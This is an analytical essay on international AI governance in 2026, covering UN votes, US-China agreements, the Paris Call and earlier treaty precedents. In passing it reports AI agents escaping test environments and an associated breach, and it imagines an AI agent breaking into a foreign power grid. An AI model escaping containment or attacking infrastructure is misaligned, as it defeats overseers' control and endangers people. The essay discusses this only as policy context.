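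The draft also supported technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, a narrower digital divide and stronger digital sovereignty. Most of these were familiar requests from developing countries. Коммерсантъ quotes a passage under which states should respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The wording closely resembles that of the American resolution of 2024, although North Korea co-sponsored this draft. Such wording has become standard in UN texts on AI, so governments can easily agree to it, and their agreement is a weak guide to what they will do.

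According to RAPSI, other governments accused Russia of setting up a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the July Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov said Russia then removed the most problematic passages during the talks and added proposals from several regional groups, but the changes were not enough to avoid a vote.

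The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while RAPSI and Коммерсантъ give 42. The figure of 47 seems more likely because it would mean that 183 states took part, exactly as many as voted on a text about sand and dust storms at that meeting. With 42 abstentions, the total would be five lower. However, EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade text at the same meeting, so it may have repeated one figure by mistake.

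The result is similar with either figure. The draft won about 58% of the yes and no votes, which was enough to pass because the UN ignores abstentions when calculating a majority. But only 41% of UN members voted for it, and more states voted no or abstained than voted yes.

The draft is not yet a resolution, and the full General Assembly is due to consider it later in December. Every UN member also sits on the Second Committee, so the Assembly usually repeats the committee's decision with slightly different vote counts. Russia would have to offer a new compromise to win over many of the 57.

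### The reasons governments gave

Delegations can explain their votes in short speeches, and in November these were more informative than the totals. EconoTimes summarises several of them:

| State or group | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| EU, represented by Ireland | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance |
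| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | For | Voted yes, but wanted states to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue |

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and setting rules for AI.

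The American complaint was probably about open source, given the criticism Russia had faced in the talks. But open-source AI was already one of the Dialogue's seven topics, so the draft did not introduce the subject. The United States has an obvious reason to resist a UN text that recommends open models, since its companies sell mostly closed ones.

Ireland's objection was about timing and control. The separate process was most likely the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. A resolution adopted in December 2026 would let its sponsors record some conclusions before the Dialogue's co-chairs had consulted governments on common understandings.

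Russia's draft would also move the work to the Second Committee, where Russia could write the text itself and pass it with a simple majority. The co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, by contrast, need wording that hardly anyone will oppose. The move looks like forum shopping within the UN, although Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing processes.

The British explanation sounds circular, because any vote shows that a text lacks consensus. Britain presumably meant that a UN position on AI should count for less if a large minority rejects it. That is a reasonable standard for soft law, but it also lets any reluctant government weaken a text by asking for a vote.

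Mexico and Zambia show that a government's vote at the UN can be a poor guide to its views. Mexico voted yes but shared some of the opponents' concern about the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, and it may well be closer to Canada than to Russia on the role of the two bodies. Zambia abstained because the plans for the Dialogue did not do enough for poorer countries, which suggests that it wanted more from the UN.

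### Has consensus broken down?

The vote totals can be read as a sign of breakdown. No state had voted against the resolutions of 2024, two opposed the Panel's members in February, and 57 opposed the Russian draft in November. Chumakov blamed disagreement over substance, saying that some states did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries, or to express concern about a few companies and governments controlling the technology. These disputes are real, and American officials have elsewhere attacked the phrase "digital sovereignty" in particular.

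The Assembly's three votes were on different texts, so comparing the totals misleadingly suggests growing opposition to a single proposal. Of the 57 states that voted against Russia's draft in November, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the Panel in February. The EU's members, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had not, and when they rejected Russia's draft, they did not say they had changed their minds about the Panel or the Dialogue.

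Russia's sponsorship of the draft probably affected the vote too. Many European governments have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success since it invaded Ukraine, and the draft had four co-sponsors, compared with more than 120 for the American text of 2024. This is an inference, because Ukraine does not appear in any of the explanations that EconoTimes summarises. The EU's worry about the 2027 review would also apply to a draft from another country.

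Developing countries' votes are better evidence that something other than the draft's content mattered. The draft included many things they had asked for, yet many of them did not support it. The G77 has more than 130 members, and at least three of the 79 yes votes (Russia, Belarus and Mexico) came from outside it, so more than 50 members must have voted no, abstained or stayed away. At the same meeting, a text on trade and development received 134 votes in favour and only three against. If the vote on the AI draft had simply divided rich countries from developing ones, its result should have been closer to that one.

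Some of those developing countries may have disliked Russia's wording, and some may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the United States or the European Union. Others may have preferred to leave the subject to the Dialogue. The vote totals don't show which of these motives applied, but none of them would mean that a country opposed help with AI.

Votes have also become routine in the committee. It decided 12 of 13 texts by vote at the November meeting on AI. At another meeting that week it voted on nine of 12, and the United States opposed several, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). A year earlier, the committee even voted on consumer product safety, approving the text by 171 to 2 with one abstention, according to the United Nations (2025) voting record. The fact that AI went to a vote is therefore not very informative, but the number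 of states that voted no stands out. Only Argentina and the United States voted no on a digital technology text in that 2025 session.

Most states that opposed Russia's draft probably did so because of procedure and sponsorship, rather than because agreement about AI had collapsed. The United States is an exception, because it has opposed UN governance of AI in several settings and under different sponsors. Judging by their votes, the other opponents still accept the Panel and the Dialogue.

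The quarrel still matters, because whoever writes a text chooses which disagreements to raise and which phrases to start from. If governments keep fighting over who writes it, the co-chairs could find it harder to reach common understandings in 2027, even on points that most governments accept. A text with similar passages on skills and access, from sponsors both sides trust, would be a much better test of whether governments disagree on the substance.

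### What the totals leave out

Vague texts pass easily, so a run of consensus decisions can make states look closer than they are. If governments negotiated something more demanding, such as a duty to report AI incidents, they would probably vote more often instead of adopting texts by consensus. More divided votes might then mean that they had begun to discuss harder questions.

Many states also do not decide their votes independently. Ireland spoke for all 27 EU members. If all of them voted no, they and the nine other opponents that EconoTimes identifies cast 36 of the 57 no votes. Governments that hope to join the EU often follow its line. Treating the 57 votes as separate judgements about AI would therefore exaggerate the breadth of the opposition. Bloc voting can also exaggerate support when G77 members vote together.

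States sometimes vote against a text because of a detail rather than its main subject. The text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to three, and the United States opposed it because of a reference to meetings in Tehran. A delegation can also record the wrong vote or miss the vote. Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later told the UN that they had meant to support the 2025 text on digital technology.

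A better record would track the same paragraphs from year to year and note which ones governments tried to delete. It would also give less weight to votes that require nothing of the state. A small country that sends an engineer to a joint testing exercise has probably done more to build shared practice than one that has voted yes on every AI resolution.

### More speeches about AI

The number of speeches that mention AI at the General Assembly's annual debate rose from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026. This shows that states are paying more attention to AI, but not whether they agree about it. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations had spoken about AI in September 2026 than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

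The rise looks especially steep because it is measured from the September 2022 debate, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few presidents had a reason to mention AI. A passing sentence also counts as much as a whole speech. Still, the rise is too large to be an accident of counting. Heads of government now think their audiences expect them to say something about AI.

Rahman noted that many of them treated AI as a question of governance, but they wanted very different things. The 128 include both Turkey's call for a UN convention and Argentina's opposition to early regulation.

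## Would one forum do better than many?

While diplomats in New York argued over Russia's draft, smaller groups made their own agreements. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 9 November France collected signatures for the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of frontier models, and ten days later the American and Chinese presidents reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. If the problem is that too many groups work on AI governance separately, these deals made it worse, but they also included promises on dangers that the UN's meetings had mostly just discussed.

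### The case for one body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine what AI governance might gain or lose from a central institution. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

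The best argument for a central body is authority. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, so the WTO affects treaties it has no part in. Where no body has this authority, rules can work against each other for decades. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, which climate negotiators were trying to cut, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on a fix. Something similar could happen with AI if one group of states promoted open models while another required developers to stop people from removing a model's safeguards.

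Taking part in a single body would also cost states less than taking part in many. Each forum has its own meetings and reports, and needs its own machine learning experts, who are expensive. Zambia complained about funding for the second Global Dialogue, which is only one of the forums.

One body would leave less room for forum shopping, which has mostly helped the powerful. Cihon, Maas and Kemp describe how developed countries kept intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development agency by moving it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. Weaker groups sometimes benefit too. Campaigners for a landmine ban got their treaty by leaving a slow disarmament forum for a new one.

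### The case for several

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. If AI kept improving at the rate the Scientific Panel gave for certain software tasks, the length of task it could finish would double at least 13 times in 91 months. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected talks on AI to be especially slow, because a few states have most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do.

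A central body can also fail in ways that are hard to repair. Companies need to lobby only one institution, and that institution may be unable to adapt when its subject changes. If it fails publicly, governments may lose interest in trying again. Several bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. Lobbying is a weaker objection than it seems, though, because a large company can afford to send people to every forum and a small charity can't.

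Separate bodies can experiment and copy what works from each other, as the Council of Europe did with the OECD's definition of an AI system. Separate efforts sometimes merge, as a collection of trade agreements did in the WTO, but that took decades.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp think a well-designed central body could be better than many forums, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also warn that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would not solve it. This warning has held up best, because the United States has objected in two different forums with mostly different members. At the G7 in 2019, it blocked a Canadian and French proposal for an international panel on AI. In 2026 it voted against the members of the UN's panel.

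They suggested watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. By this test, the record in 2026 is mixed. The bodies' principles rarely contradict one another outright, and the UN and the OECD have agreed to work together. The bodies have had less success filling gaps. Within four months of the breach at Hugging Face in July, two groups had promised to share information about AI incidents, but neither had agreed on what counts as an incident.

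### Strengthening what already exists

In 2024 Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in the journal *International Affairs* that governments should strengthen the institutions they already have. They thought an ambitious new institution was unrealistic because of competition between states, dysfunctional international bodies and disagreement over priorities. They considered it more achievable to coordinate existing bodies better and give them more staff and expertise, which could also help governments adapt as the technology changed.

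The advice to strengthen existing bodies is sensible, but it has become harder to follow. The UN has since had to cut its budget, and the United States is about to leave UNESCO. Strengthening these bodies also does little for frontier safety, because the international network that tests advanced models does not include China.

Proposals for a new body usually model it on an existing one. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), scholars have suggested versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to such borrowing, including that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that governments do not share the alarm that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

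Some researchers doubt that one approach can suit all of AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) separates commercial AI from strategic AI, which includes military programmes and the contest over chips. Standards bodies, regulators and companies can govern commercial AI through overlapping institutions. The paper argues that on the strategic side, rival powers run opposed security systems with incompatible aims, so they have no shared project for such institutions to manage. If so, better coordination among existing bodies would help mainly with commercial uses, and the rivals would have to settle strategic uses directly with each other. This division is hard to apply in practice because the same frontier model can serve both purposes.

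*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* recommends finding ways to translate between national systems instead of relying on universal standards. For example, Chinese and American regulators could publish a table showing which of their tests measure the same danger. They wouldn't need a common forum to do this, but their officials would have to talk to each other regularly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical. It accepts that diplomacy is prudent but recommends that the United States put most of its effort into domestic governance, because opportunities for international agreement may be brief and the country is more likely to use them if it already has methods that work. It also expects private governance organisations to work across borders more easily than governments do. But most countries have no frontier developers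 and little influence over private American bodies, so they would be accepting someone else's rules.

Chesterman makes a related criticism of Maas's book, which also rejects a single blueprint. He objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, which hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies. The same objection applies to much of the debate about one forum or many. Nobody can choose between them for the whole world, because each government chooses where to send its own diplomats.

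### Breadth and depth

An agreement's breadth is how many states take part, and its depth is how much it makes them change. Broader agreements are often shallower. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains few legal obligations, partly so that the American president could join without Senate approval. This left every other party with a weaker treaty, and the United States has since withdrawn twice.

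The economist Scott Barrett explained part of this in 1994 with a model of environmental treaties that nobody can enforce. A country stays in such a treaty only if leaving would make it worse off. When full cooperation would bring large gains, each country is strongly tempted to let the others bear the costs, so only a small group stays in. A treaty can keep many members mainly when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

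George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group should start with the states willing to go furthest and admit others later, because reluctant states that join at the start help set the terms and keep them weak.

An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose ten states are discussing how far to restrain frontier development, on a scale from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (a complete halt). Two of them have 90% of the world's capability. The Scientific Panel found that the United States and China have about that share of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. One would accept a restraint of up to 2, and the other up to 3. The remaining eight states have 10% of the capability between them and would accept up to 6. An agreement can be only as strict as its least willing member allows. Multiplying its level of restraint by the share of capability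 it covers gives a rough measure of its effect.

| Who agrees | Restraint | Capability covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| The two leaders | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| The other eight | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| The leaders at 2, and the other eight separately at 6 | 2 and 6 | 100% | 2.4 |

An agreement among all ten does better than one among only the two leaders or only the other eight, but it beats the leaders' agreement only narrowly. If including the eight lowered the compromise from 2 to 1.7, the leaders would have done better on their own. The eight achieve little by themselves, however strict they are.

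Two agreements side by side do best because they let willing states go further. A single treaty could do the same if it set different duties for different members, so the result doesn't show that several forums are better than one.

The arithmetic leaves out legitimacy and access to AI, which are among the things governments care about most. Eight states with no say in the leaders' agreement might see it as a way to keep them behind, and refuse to cooperate when the leaders later needed their help. A state with no computing power might accept strict rules in exchange for some, but a deal that covers only restraint offers it nothing in return.

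Future entrants could reverse the ranking. If the eight increased their share of capability from 10% to 40%, the effect of the leaders' agreement would fall to 1.2 and the effect of the eight's agreement would rise to 2.4, more than all ten could achieve at level 2. Open models and cheaper chips make such a change more likely. The measure also assumes that harm is proportional to capability, but one careless developer with a modest model could help somebody make a weapon, so the measure may understate the importance of a small state outside an agreement.

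### The American and Chinese incident channel

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Xi's state visit to Washington in September went further. The White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry also announced a channel, and both governments said the dialogue would meet in or before November (Fortune, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*), but it is unclear whether it did.

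The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A similar channel for AI incidents could be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese officials would urgently need to know whether the US government had ordered it, and a quick, credible answer might prevent retaliation. The two governments do not have to agree about AI safety for this to work.

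But they have not said when they would use it. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that test, the United States might not have had to tell China about the Hugging Face breach, since both companies involved were American. Officials in other countries could still have learned a lot from an early warning about how the agents escaped.

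The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's official account of their November meeting still called it artificial intelligence. The difference matters mainly because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a channel for "super intelligence incidents" needs a definition that clearly includes the agents companies use now.

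The September deal is close to zero on the scale in the invented example. It requires neither government to slow down, test or give up anything, which is probably why both could accept it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not specify them.

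The main evidence for an agreement is a CNBC interview the next day with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's but does not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but it lists no agreement on AI. It reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had said much the same in Washington, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published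 by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first mentioning "any military decisions" and later saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A ship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles might break the first version but not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is involved but has hardly made the decision. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

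In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden set a precedent by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was much narrower than the Shenzhen understanding would be if both governments wrote it down, but it concerned a specific decision, and the White House published it in an official account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding is so far an American minister's description of a conversation.

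Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. His claim is plausible, since neither country gains from a war that a machine starts by mistake. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

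### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people joined the discussions, many of them by video. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has three main commitments:

- The signatories will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of them.
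- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and build ways to shut the models down. Governments recognise that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.
- Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

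The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research and campaign groups. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. Others can still sign the declaration.

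Published versions of the text also differ slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which means checking that others keep their promises. Verification is the hardest item on the list, and the text does not specify who would do it.

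The promise on shutdown is the most concrete. It covers training and a company's internal use as well as models available to customers. The wider coverage matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments in July, not from a public product.

Elsewhere the wording is much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the main national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government, which did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion on its behalf. The signatories acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from open models and want to preserve the benefits of publishing them, but they don't say what to do when safety and openness conflict. The text sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a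 developer must stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

### Do the deals fit the theory?

| | Incident channel, September | Shenzhen, November | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | United States and China | United States and China, by the American account | Nine states and nine or ten companies |
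| Main terms | A dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents | Human involvement in military decisions | Common testing, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting |
| Main gaps | No definition of an incident | No agreed public text | No deadlines or limits on risk; several leading powers and companies absent |

The deals partly fit the trade-off between breadth and depth. The states that signed the Paris Call promised the most but have a small share of the world's frontier capability, while the United States and China have most of it and promised little. However, the trade-off also predicts that smaller groups will reach deeper agreements, and the United States and China were the smallest group and reached the shallowest ones. The most capable states were also the least willing to commit, and excluding other countries from the talks does not change that.

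Counting only the nine states that signed the Paris Call greatly understates how much AI capability it covers. Companies build frontier models, and two of the leading American developers signed the Call even though their government did not. But the companies can abandon their promises more easily than they could break a law, and their rivals Google and Meta have made no such promises in Paris.

The Call probably fits the design Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe, since it started with willing states and stayed open to others. It is doubtful that more states will join, because the shared test results are meant to be public and a state can read them without signing. Signatories could offer new members extra benefits, such as early warnings or help with testing, but they should not keep warnings about dangerous models from everyone else.

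### Could these deals lead back to the UN?

The Paris Call mentions the Security Council's September meeting among the efforts it builds on. It does not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, or propose to bring anything to the General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel, and his organisation LawZero supports the Call. But the next forum may be the G20, where Britain wants to raise international AI norms during its 2027 presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China but leaves out most of the world, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI, Stan reports.

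The Paris signatories can most easily bring their work into the UN as evidence. If they publish comparable test results, the Scientific Panel can use the results in its next report without asking any government to approve a text. A common way of classifying incidents could follow. If the signatories finish it in time and do not treat it as theirs alone, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue might propose it to all UN members as part of the common understandings due in 2027.

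The American and Chinese channel is much less likely to move. A crisis line works partly because few people are on it, and the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. China might like to present the arrangement at the UN as a model for others. If the two governments agree on a definition of an incident, they could still publish it for other countries to adopt and keep the line itself private.

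None of the three deals replaces the UN, because none offers computing power, training or money to countries that lack them. Sierra Leone is the only African state among the Paris signatories, and no Latin American state has signed. For most developing countries, the UN and WAICO remain the main places to ask for help. But small groups could take over frontier safety and leave capacity-building to the UN. That might speed up work on testing and incidents, but it would leave most governments with no say over the most dangerous systems. It would also give the leading powers less reason to offer anything at the UN in return for cooperation on safety.

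## What stands in the way, and how have earlier UN processes dealt with it?

On 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres used a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to ask all UN members to write a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Many governments share his worries, but they would face obstacles that diplomats have met before in talks on cyberattacks, nuclear material, ozone-destroying chemicals, autonomous weapons and aircraft. Most of those talks made some progress, though rarely as fast as Guterres wants.

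### Rival tracks and the two cybersecurity groups

Russia first raised information security in the General Assembly in 1998, and small groups of government experts then discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. For example, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams. On 23 December that year, the Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

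The next expert group failed in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how international law, including the right to self-defence, applies to cyberattacks. In late 2018 the Assembly approved both a Russian proposal for a working group open to every UN member, by 119 votes to 46, and a US proposal for another group of 25 experts, by 138 votes to 12. At least 64 states must have voted for both.

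The UN then had two groups working on almost the same subject. They avoided contradicting each other, partly because every country in the smaller group could also attend the larger one. Both reached consensus in the spring of 2021 on reports that reaffirmed the 2015 norms. That autumn Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution backing a single working group, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The working group later set up a directory of officials to contact in a cyber emergency. In July 2025 states agreed to replace the group with a permanent forum.

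The nearest parallel in AI is Russia's November draft, which would open a second negotiation beside the Global Dialogue. Both would belong to the General Assembly, so the Assembly could combine them in a later resolution. The comparison is much weaker for WAICO and Pax Silica, because they have their own members and projects and the Assembly cannot merge them.

The cybersecurity groups could also fall back on norms that all the main powers had accepted, and governments have nothing as specific on AI. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay led the safety theme at the Geneva Dialogue. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they want the UN to develop a "common reference baseline" for safety from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code, the companies' Seoul commitments and engineering standards. This would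 save time, but negotiators would still have to argue about how much risk to accept.

The merger solved only the problem of having two groups. Governments accused one another of serious cyberattacks before, during and after the split.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

In September Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if they were isolated and nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Elders, a group of former presidents and other public figures, want a system of AI safety rules that draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

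President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the IAEA started work in July 1957. Its first inspection rules came in 1961 and covered only small reactors. The NPT, in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

Nuclear inspection is mostly accounting. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors check the records by weighing and sampling the material, and they install seals and cameras. Their threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly what the IAEA assumes a country would need for a first bomb.

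The IAEA's nuclear inspection system can miss whatever a government does not declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to sign.

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Very few companies can make them, and a data centre with many thousands of them uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a monitoring system based on these chips. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the training they describe could have produced the snapshots. Governments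 would also track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Such a system might catch a company that broke a limit on the size of training runs. It would be much less useful once training had finished, because a model can be copied without anything going missing, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. Any threshold would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little. Testing the finished model is an alternative, but the tests are still unreliable, so it would be easier for inspectors to confirm that a company had run an agreed test than that its model was safe.

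The politics are even less favourable. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty they designed did not require inspections of their own arsenals. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The two strongest powers would therefore have to accept the kind of checks that the United States and the Soviet Union largely avoided.

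### Restraint in return for access

The NPT was also a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its parties to cooperate in using it. The five countries allowed to keep their weapons promised to negotiate disarmament "in good faith", but the treaty set no deadline. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons. Developing countries therefore have reason to want deadlines in any similar promise about frontier AI.

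The Montreal Protocol of 1987 produced a better deal. Rich countries had used most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, but China and India were planning to make millions of refrigerators with them and did not join at first. The protocol already gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 its members added a fund to cover the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years, including $80 million that depended on China and India joining. Both had joined by 1992. Developing and industrial countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs the fund, and it has since approved more than $4 billion of projects.

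The protocol also put pressure on countries outside it, because members agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with them. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron made a similar suggestion, that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to allAfrica (2026).

Current proposals on AI would give countries access to computing power without requiring restraint in return. Participants at Bridgetown wanted governments, companies and philanthropists to provide every country with a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. At a workshop summarised by Digital Watch in *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, speakers looked to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, for lessons such as giving recipients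 a role in running the scheme and keeping its funding sustainable.

China and India could have undone much of the ozone treaty's work by staying out, so rich countries paid to help them comply. A similar bargain is harder to strike over AI, because most countries that want access to the technology cannot build a dangerous frontier model and so have little to give up in return. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the chemicals the ozone treaty restricted, but there is no harmless substitute for a government that wants the most capable AI.

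A regional pool could still be part of a bargain. Several Caribbean governments could, for example, share a data centre with American chips, agree to report any large training run there, and let inspectors check the records. The supplier would worry less about misuse, and the governments would get computing power they could not afford separately. But countries can already get American chips through Pax Silica or join WAICO for Chinese help, so they might not accept a UN offer with stricter conditions.

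### Autonomous weapons and the power to block

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks produced 11 guiding principles in 2019 but no treaty. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, even about procedure. Russia held up the agenda for one meeting in March 2022, less than two weeks after it invaded Ukraine, so delegates had to begin with informal talks.

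Supporters of new rules then took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 votes to 3. A third passed easily in 2025, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it. The resolutions led to a report by the Secretary-General and consultations in New York, which included countries outside the convention, but they did not start negotiations on a treaty.

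In July 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026, a longer deadline than the one he has now set on AI risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that negotiations should begin urgently.

A majority of states can do more than request reports if it is willing to proceed without the others. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus. The General Assembly adopted the same text five days later by 154 votes to 3. However, China and Russia abstained, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

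An agreement without the strongest powers can also lose members later. Most of the world joined the 1997 ban on landmines, but Russia did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the ban because they fear a Russian attack. A government that had agreed to limit its own AI developers might also consider leaving if a rival outside the agreement kept building.

The comparison holds well for binding limits on frontier AI, which would achieve little if the United States and China objected. It matters less for advice that governments apply at home. If 150 states voted for a common form for reporting incidents, they could all start using it even if the other states disagreed.

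### Companies with the knowledge, delegations without the staff

AI companies know much more about their models than diplomats do, and many governments have hardly anyone who can check what the companies tell them. The UN's technology envoy, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

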